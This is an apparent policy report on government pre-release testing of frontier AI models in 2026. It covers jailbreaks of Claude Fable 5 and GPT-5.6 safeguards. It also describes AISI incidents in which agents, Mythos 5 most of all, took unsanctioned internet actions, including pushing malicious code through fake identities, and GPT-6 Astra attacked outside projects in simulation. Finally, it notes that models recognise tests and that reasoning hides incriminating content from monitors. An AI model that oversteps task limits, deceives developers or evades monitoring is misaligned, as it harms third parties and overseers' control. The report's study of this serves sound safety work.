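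Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to make sure the whole government agreed, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He used the word "approve" although American testing of new models was officially voluntary, including under an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

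### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot weigh the extra false alarms against the added protection.

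Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures are evidence against the first claim and for the second. The classifier may also do little to slow an attacker, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The classifier would matter more if someone used the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but Anthropic did not report testing that.

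CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", which is the main public evidence of CAISI's conclusions. The statement leaves out how long CAISI tested, which attacks it tried, whether it found any jailbreaks and how much better the new safeguards did. "Extraordinarily strong" may be Anthropic's phrase rather than CAISI's.

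| Tester | When | Finding | Main public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, the US government and private testers | Before the release on 9 June | No universal jailbreak by Anthropic's account, though AISI had partial success | Anthropic, including a summary in AISI's own words |
| Amazon | By 11 June | A reworded request got around a refusal | Anthropic and Moussouris |
| CAISI | New safeguards between 12 and 30 June; date for the old ones not given | Both versions very strong | One sentence from Anthropic |

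Lutnick's decision to lift the controls is consistent with a favourable verdict, but he might also have acted because of Anthropic's promises or pressure from industry. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its assessment of them was a poor reason to ban the model. Both accounts could be true if the government's evaluation measured what the model could do without safeguards, or if CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the order.

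### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

The case for the recall starts from the power of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic can hardly dispute that power, since it had advertised the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost all human experts. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. But the security professionals who signed the open letter wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

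Because Fable 5 is the same model, its safeguards keep those abilities from the public, so officials had reason to care about any breach. Moussouris denied that there had been one, arguing that defenders need models to fix code. But Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws, then found them when the researchers changed the wording. Anthropic called this a bypass, though of a rule it had deliberately made stricter than necessary.

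The weakest part of the government's case is its inference from this breach to a serious danger. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Adversaries could have used Amazon's technique, but they would have gained only what weaker models already offered. To justify a recall, the government needed evidence that someone could progress from small breaches to the model's most dangerous abilities. AISI's interim results were better evidence of that than Amazon's report, because AISI had sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. Anthropic had published those results on the day of the launch, and the launch still went ahead.

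Even a serious danger would not justify a recall if a quicker repair could remove the danger. Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that patching a classifier often takes one to ten days, so with a 90-minute deadline it had no real choice but to withdraw the models. The government responds that Anthropic could have paused access while it worked on a patch. That is a fair criticism, but Anthropic had reviewed the technique and thought it minor, and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

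A recall also has drawbacks. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to repair important software lost it for two weeks or more, while attackers could still use other models. The signatories of the open letter thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly.

Anthropic's broadest objection was that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in use is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. An administration official told Axios that the government was concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above, which would exclude weaker models such as GPT-5.5. But other companies would soon have models at that level, and the government would have grounds to recall any of them under the same standard, because they would have narrow jailbreaks too.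 Within two weeks OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

On the public evidence, Amazon's technique did not justify an open-ended ban. The government could more easily have defended a pause of a few days, because officials had an alarming report about a very capable model and little time to verify it. Classified evidence might change that judgement, but Lutnick's letter contained none, and officials have not described any since.

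### What Anthropic promised

On 30 June Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government:

- **Testing before release.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Its own staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- **Sharing information.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
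- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic acknowledged that the list mixes existing work with new proposals. The promise to provide new safeguards for retesting could be the most useful, because an outside retest is better evidence that a fix works than the company's own figures. However, Anthropic did not say how many days of early access the government would get, who decides which models qualify, or whether it would delay a launch if testers had not finished. AISI was still testing Fable 5 when it was released, and the commitments do not rule out this happening again. Anthropic also did not promise to publish the test results.

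### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one, based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
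- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

In a fuller draft, Anthropic proposed adding up the scores to place each jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Raters may raise the final level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak goes into the lowest category, no matter how broad or easy to find it is.

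Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

By the same logic, Amazon's technique would probably score zero, since weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did. The finding that took the model offline around the world would have been rated only "informational". That rating is reasonable for what the researchers demonstrated, but it is also what Anthropic had argued for throughout the dispute. The government, however, worried that a small breach might be a sign of larger ones to come. The draft addresses that worry only by giving raters discretion, for instance when a jailbreak would take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous in combination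 with others.

The capability score also depends on who runs the comparison with other models. Anthropic ran it for Amazon's technique. If a government tester ran it instead and published the result, officials and companies could argue about the same evidence the next time someone reported a jailbreak.

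## The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

While Claude Fable 5 was offline, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026, CAISI tested it further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government's wish to test the model clearly affected the launch date, but it is much less clear whether the testers' findings did.

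### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to PBS, he had cancelled a signing in May because he disliked an earlier draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

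One is a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

Under the order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Some news reports simplified this, including *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), which described the period as 30 days before public release. The public could wait longer than that, because the order does not limit how long trusted partners can have the model before it is released publicly.

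The order gives the NSA the leading role in judging models. It does not mention CAISI, and it requires the agencies in charge only to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST.

The order also states that nothing in the section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. This does not limit the government's other powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed out that it sets up a good deal of machinery for reviewing models before release.

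### The request and the preview

That system did not yet exist when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with commerce secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

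The same report, again citing an unnamed source, said the government's reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that description. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a browser component, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5%, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 74.2% and far above GPT-5.5's 47.9%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found a smaller advance, with Sol about as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real products, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April without such a restriction. Officials therefore had reason to be cautious, but no proof that Sol was as dangerous as Mythos.

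Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. According to Quartz, Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government names, the government gave feedback, and the first customers were those the government had approved. Officials could therefore apparently keep a customer out of the preview, although OpenAI's announcement does not make that clear.

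OpenAI accepted the request but publicly objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider release within weeks.

### Whether OpenAI needed permission

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, the approval followed further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late that night OpenAI announced it would release the model on Thursday.

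A White House official disputed that the government gives permission for releases. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's bar on mandatory licensing and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

This is probably right as a description of the law. There is no public sign that the government sent OpenAI a formal order, demanded a licence or threatened penalties. Lutnick had done all three in his letter to Anthropic.

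It is less convincing as a description of events. If officials approved customers one at a time, OpenAI did not fully control the scope of the preview. Lutnick reportedly wanted agencies to have approved the model, and a week before the reported green light he wrote that officials worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI also announced its launch date the day of the reported green light, although that might only mean that the source already knew the company's plans.

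The request to OpenAI is best read as voluntary in law but very hard to refuse in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* remarked that the case "shows just how voluntary that review really is". Less than two weeks before Altman and Lutnick spoke, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline within hours, after the competitor did not agree to withdraw them voluntarily. OpenAI did not need to be threatened to see the risk of refusing.

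Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan thought this worse than an open licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. A company that applies for a formal licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, but OpenAI could do neither. The White House's position that it does not grant permission also spares officials from having to explain their decisions or publish the tests behind them. Officials were slow to publish even the voluntary framework after finalising it in August.

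### Changes between the preview and the launch

According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman told CNBC on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Quartz (2026) reported that he described federal reviewers raising concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say what OpenAI had changed.

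This credit from the developer is vague. Altman also called the government's technical abilities "impressive", and he had good reason to compliment officials who might review his next model.

OpenAI published one system card at the start of the preview and another at the public launch, so readers can check what changed between them.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
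| Risk rating | High for cyber and for biological and chemical misuse | The same |
| OpenAI's conclusion about its safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period" | Sufficient for general release |
| Best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search | Success cut from 10% to 0% | The same figures |
| High-risk cyber activity that monitoring caught in tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| General approach to cyber misuse | Layered safeguards | "More conservative", with an option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model |
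| Access limits | Identity checks for the most sensitive cyber work | Stronger account security as well, and new limits on high-risk entities and places |
| Outside attempts to jailbreak the safeguards | No results | Results from AISI and four private organisations |

The main safeguards were in place before the preview. The June card already describes the new classifiers, the monitor and the account bans. By then, OpenAI had also finished blocking the best jailbreak found by its automated search, so that fix could not have resulted from CAISI's further testing or the extra two weeks.

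The monitoring system's detection rates for dangerous cyber activity changed little between the two cards. Detection of dangerous requests rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while detection of dangerous answers fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. The biology figures are identical, which suggests that OpenAI changed either its cyber monitoring or the cyber test during the preview.

The most visible addition to the final card is the "more conservative" approach, which OpenAI mentioned alongside the roughly tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity. That figure compares Sol with earlier models, not with the preview version, so some or all of the increase may predate 26 June. But the June card mentions neither the figure nor the option to retry requests, which OpenAI introduced because it expected the safeguards to interfere with harmless work. OpenAI therefore probably tightened its filters between the two cards.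 Detection results could have stayed flat if the filters now covered more kinds of request, because the test measures only how much high-risk activity the monitor catches.

The new limits on "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions" look most like something officials would have asked for. U.S. officials worried mainly that foreign adversaries would use such models, and the order against Fable 5 had excluded foreigners altogether. OpenAI did not say which jurisdictions it meant or who proposed the limits.

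Jailbreak tests by outside organisations probably led to further repairs. The four private organisations had 23 days of access before the preview and another 13 before the public launch. OpenAI may have made at least some of the repairs prompted by their findings and AISI's during the extra two weeks. If so, the American government's request improved the safeguards by giving OpenAI more time to act on outside findings.

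The delay may also have changed what the public learned. The June card's chapter on safeguards contains no results from AISI, so customers relying on it could not have known that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI might have written a fuller card if it had planned a public launch on 26 June, and AISI might not have had its results by then. But the public received a warning about the jailbreaks on the day GPT-5.6 became publicly available, and without the delay that warning might have come after the launch or not at all.

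Little about CAISI's part is public. The final card has sections on AISI's tests but none on CAISI's. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits "expert organizations" and trusted partners, but not the US government, with helping to strengthen the safeguards during the preview. There is no public list of the attacks CAISI tried or the weaknesses it found, so outsiders can't connect any of the changes in the table to its work.

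### A delay to test and a delay to repair

Government testing can delay a launch because testers find a problem that the company needs time to fix, or because the company waits for the testing to be done. The second kind of delay happens even if the testers find no problems.

The delay to GPT-5.6 began as a wait for testing. Reports in June attributed it to the model's general capability and Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to examine it, and mentioned no specific flaw. By then, OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, having worked with them since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June. An assessment of the model's abilities may therefore have prompted the request, even if a flaw in its safeguards did not.

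Reviewers raised concerns that OpenAI then had to resolve, which could have prolonged the delay. But Altman had told staff before the preview that he hoped to release the model to the public a "couple of weeks later", and he did so after 13 days. The findings therefore did not delay the launch much beyond his estimate, though that estimate may have included time for fixes.

The evidence that the government caused the delay is much stronger than the evidence that it led to any particular repair. In a public document at the time, OpenAI gave the government's request as its reason for the delay and complained about the request. A company is unlikely to complain in public about a restriction it would have chosen anyway.

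In the same announcement, however, OpenAI justified a "phased release" partly by its own uncertainty about how people might use or combine the model's abilities. Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the public launch. OpenAI might therefore have started with some kind of preview without being asked, or it might have planned the tests to fill a delay it already expected. Without knowing the original launch date, outsiders cannot say exactly how many of the 13 days were due to the government.

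Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how dangerous an earlier launch would have been. Mowshowitz guessed that OpenAI's safeguards were robust enough for now, and thought that the White House had misunderstood what was worrying about Fable 5 and was making the same mistake with Sol. He wrote this before OpenAI disclosed AISI's jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks are a fairly good reason to have taken two more weeks, but they give less support for ending the preview when OpenAI did, because AISI expected to find more.

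### Why the government treated OpenAI more gently

The government used a legal order to cut off access to Fable 5 with 90 minutes' warning, and the model stayed offline for nearly three weeks. It asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which about 20 customers could use in the meantime, though the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 were arguably worse. Forkast called this a "notable policy asymmetry". AISI's jailbreaks let GPT-5.6 finish long hacking tasks, while its attack on Fable 5 did so only unreliably. The Amazon technique that led to the order against Fable 5 was even weaker.

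The difference in capability between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 seems too small to explain why they were treated so differently. A jailbreak is more dangerous if it unlocks a more capable model, and the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the stronger of the two. But Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, scored 78% on ExploitBench, less than five percentage points above Sol. According to Quartz, both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5.

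mtslive, in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, suggested that presentation mattered. OpenAI had placed its model just below Mythos, and a flashier launch that stressed the dangers might have provoked a harsher response. OpenAI did emphasise that Sol fell short of its Critical level. This can explain only so much, since officials restricted the model anyway and reportedly thought it comparable to Mythos.

American officials may also not have known about AISI's findings when they dropped their objections. OpenAI published them on 9 July, two days after officials reportedly cleared the launch. AISI or OpenAI could have told the government privately, but neither has said that it did. By contrast, Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary about the Fable 5 technique. The government may have reacted more strongly to that technique, the less serious of the two findings, because a senior official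 had heard about it directly.

The timing also favoured OpenAI. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when Amazon raised the alarm, so any restriction meant taking the model away from people who were using it. GPT-5.6 was unreleased, so the government could ask for a delay without cutting off any users. Officials had also just seen how disruptive it was to withdraw a model already in use.

OpenAI's cooperation is probably the most important difference between the two cases. It briefed the administration early, accepted the request to wait and sent experts to Washington. Anthropic had also given notice of its launch but did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. The administration treated OpenAI more gently, which is consistent with its claim that it acted against Anthropic only as a last resort, although officials have an interest in blaming Anthropic.

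The remaining explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In *Fables*, longerramblings argued that the request to OpenAI appears to rule out the idea that the administration was simply targeting Anthropic out of spite, but noted that an export control order with no clear timeline or justification was far more heavy-handed. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, so for the next few days both companies were offering their strongest models only to customers the government had accepted.

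Hostility toward Anthropic is still a plausible reason for the choice of method. It could have made officials quicker to reject the company's judgement that the jailbreak was minor, and less willing to give it a few days to respond. Cooperation and timing can explain most of the difference, but not why the deadline was only 90 minutes.

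## Findings about model behaviour and the developers' replies

Government testers have also reported models doing harmful things without being asked. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. There is no public sign that either finding changed a release. The findings were followed mostly by published explanations, stricter testing rules and more monitoring.

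### The incident of July 2026

On 25 July AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, one already in use and one new. In each run, an agent (a model that works through many steps by itself with software tools) had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

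| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. The access was meant to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

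In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

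Mythos 5 looks much worse than the other models in these figures, but 9 out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that Sol, too, had used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. A single early run may therefore have made later ones more likely to go wrong.

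AISI's own choices contributed. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the runs began, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

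### Whether the model mistook real people for simulated ones

AISI said in August that it could not tell how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets were real. A model that would attack people even if it knew they were real is more dangerous than one that mistakes them for part of an exercise, because better information would not stop it.

To investigate, AISI replayed the test in simulation and published the results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, as it had in July, that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

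If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, it should have said, when asked in the replays, that an attack would harm nobody. It didn't, which is some evidence against this more innocent explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's answer to a direct question may have little to do with what it does in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built a broader test, with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model gets a cybersecurity challenge and might attack people unconnected with it. They found similar problems in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result from a simulated test.

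Anthropic examined the July records separately and published its conclusions on the same day in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

### What AISI and the companies changed

The announced changes mostly concern how people test and watch the models.

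| Organisation | Change | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Internet access only where testers can justify it, with finer controls on what agents can reach | Test setup |
| AISI | Checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route | Test setup |
| AISI | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test | Monitoring |
| Anthropic | A temporary stop to outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then new requirements for outside testers | Test setup |
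| OpenAI | A review of outside testing, and recommended security controls for testers | Test setup |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all work that Astra does as an agent, including in training and tests | Monitoring |

The finding first affected the government's own testing. When AISI discovered the incident, it stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. On 1 October, about nine weeks later, AISI published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work. It also searched its records for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

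AISI's incident was one of several that summer, so it is hard to attribute the companies' changes to AISI. In tests by the security company Irregular, a configuration error connected OpenAI models to the internet, and one of them broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic had similar incidents, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access but did. The company commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate those incidents independently. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes Anthropic's pause and new requirements as a response to the incidents as a group.

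OpenAI's monitoring has even weaker links to AISI's finding. OpenAI announced it on 7 August along with other precautions for a model that might reach its Critical rating. It had already tightened its controls on training and testing after a separate incident of its own involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI did not tell OpenAI about Sol's two actions until 3 August. OpenAI replied the next day, acknowledging that the actions went beyond what AISI had authorised and promising to review how it agrees on the scope, internet access and monitoring of outside tests. It announced no change to Sol or to who could use it.

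Mythos 5 was already available only to invited partners in Project Glasswing. AISI stressed that its test conditions did not match commercial use, which is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from Fable 5, the public version. That caveat is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's classifiers. In June the US government had forced both models offline over a much less serious finding, but there is no public sign that it considered doing so again.

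### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

AISI used what it learned from these attacks to design a new test, and tried it on GPT-6 Astra. The model got a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models generated everything Astra encountered, so it could not reach any real system. AISI then counted how often Astra attacked software projects unrelated to the challenge.

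Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. For example, it wrote malicious contributions to outside projects and created fake identities to deceive developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Users can therefore easily prevent most of these attacks by including that limit in their instructions. But the two remaining attacks are in one respect more worrying than the other 60, because Astra broke a clear rule.

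Astra does not seem to have attacked because it was unaware of the limits. In the runs most likely to produce an attack, it always considered in its written reasoning what was within the scope of the task. Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often wrote in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, sometimes because it had spotted real inaccuracies. AISI acknowledged that the result would be notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation.

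In a separate set of simulations, however, AISI had Astra help with AI safety research and found no case in which the model sabotaged the work.

OpenAI had the 12% result by the day of release, since it published the figure in Astra's system card on 3 September. It released the model anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" and left out AISI's finding. On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The system card gives no such comparison, so its readers could not tell that Astra had done worse than its predecessors on this test. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew this before the launch.

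OpenAI extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses software tools. This could catch the kind of attack AISI described, but OpenAI attributed the change to its own internal use of Astra, not to AISI's test. The monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Monitoring is considerably more effective when it also covers the model's actions.

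### Whether newer models behave better

In OpenAI's own tests, unlike in AISI's, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Astra never attacked it, while Sol did so 55.4% of the time. In another, Astra tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding work and found 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol.

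Both sets of results could be right, because a model can improve overall while getting worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's planted target was a service close to the assigned task, while AISI's simulation appeared to give access to the whole internet. Astra is also more capable than its predecessors, so some of the increase AISI found may come from a greater ability to carry out a long deception rather than a greater tendency to try one. OpenAI cautioned that finding no attacks on its planted target did not mean Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

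Good results are also harder to trust when models recognise tests. In OpenAI's replays of coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol. That is good evidence of a real improvement in ordinary coding, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception over three days, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo considered such low rates weak evidence because Astra's reasoning so often mentioned being tested.

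In AISI's October replays, Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often stated that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate. In the replays, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. This makes the question harder to answer, because what a model writes about its situation may be a poor guide to why it acts.

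Even if the improvement is real, there is little reason to attribute it to AISI's findings. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's hacking abilities by 7 August, four days after AISI told it about Sol's actions, so the incident could have influenced only the last part of Astra's training. OpenAI built the test with the planted target in response to the Hugging Face incident, and says it did not train Astra on anything designed to match that test. Anthropic had less than three months between the incident and the October results. That may have been long enough to adjust a nearly finished model, but the company was already investigating its own incidents and would have had reason to make such changes without AISI.

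### Why behaviour is harder to repair than a safeguard

When testers find a jailbreak, they can give the developer the text that caused the failure, and engineers can rerun it to check a patch. Testers who report a model's behaviour have no text that reliably reproduces it, because the same model given the same task may attack on one attempt and not on the next seven.

Developers need many runs to tell whether a fix has worked. If a model attacks in 12% of runs, 24 runs without an attack are enough to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. A developer would need about 3,000 such runs to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and those runs would cover only the situations it had thought to test.

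The cause is also harder to find. AISI took almost three months to publish its analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and it is still unclear how much the model's belief that it was in a simulation contributed. A classifier that looks for harmful requests may not help much in these cases, because the user asks for legitimate work and the harmful idea comes from the model. A classifier that checks the model's actions might do better. AISI had switched the classifiers off in July, so the incident was not a test of whether they would have stopped the attack.

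Changing a model's tendency to attack usually requires further training, which can alter the model in other ways. It can also mislead the developer. A model penalised for attacking in simulated tests may learn to avoid such attacks everywhere, or only in settings that resemble a test, and the measured rate of attacks would fall in both cases. A developer can act faster by restricting what an agent can access, requiring a person's approval for risky steps or stating the limits of a task more clearly. These measures reduce the danger but leave the tendency in place, and they protect only the users who adopt them.

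## What system cards say about government testing

AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks became public on launch day because OpenAI put it in the model's system card. Developers choose how much to say about a government test in a card. Some include pages of findings, while others include a single sentence or nothing. California and the European Union now regulate some disclosures about outside testing, but neither requires developers to publish a government tester's findings.

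### Five levels of disclosure

A card's account of government testing can be at any of five levels. The examples are invented.

| Level | What readers learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing | None |
| Bare mention | A government body tested the model | "AISI tested the model before release." |
| Subjects | What the testers examined | "AISI tested the model's hacking abilities and our safeguards." |
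| Results | What the testers found | "AISI found two universal jailbreaks." |
| Results and response | What the developer did about it | "AISI found two universal jailbreaks, and we blocked both before launch." |

Only the last level gives readers evidence that a test changed something, because it includes both what the testers found and what the developer did next. Results alone still help readers judge how dangerous a model is. A list of subjects at least shows what the testers examined, so readers don't mistake a test of hacking abilities for a comprehensive one.

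The levels measure how much a card discloses about a test, not how good the test was, so a full account of a hurried test ranks above a bare mention of a thorough one. A card can be at different levels for different testers, or for different tests by the same tester.

It also matters whether the tester wrote or at least approved the text. A company that summarises someone else's findings can drop a caveat or pick the most flattering comparison without writing anything false. Anthropic avoided this problem in its card for Claude Fable 5 by including AISI's own summary, which was much more informative than the company's later statement about the same tests.

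### Ten cards compared

In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (December 2024), OpenAI disclosed that the British and American institutes had tested a version of the model, but said their evaluations were "not included in this report".

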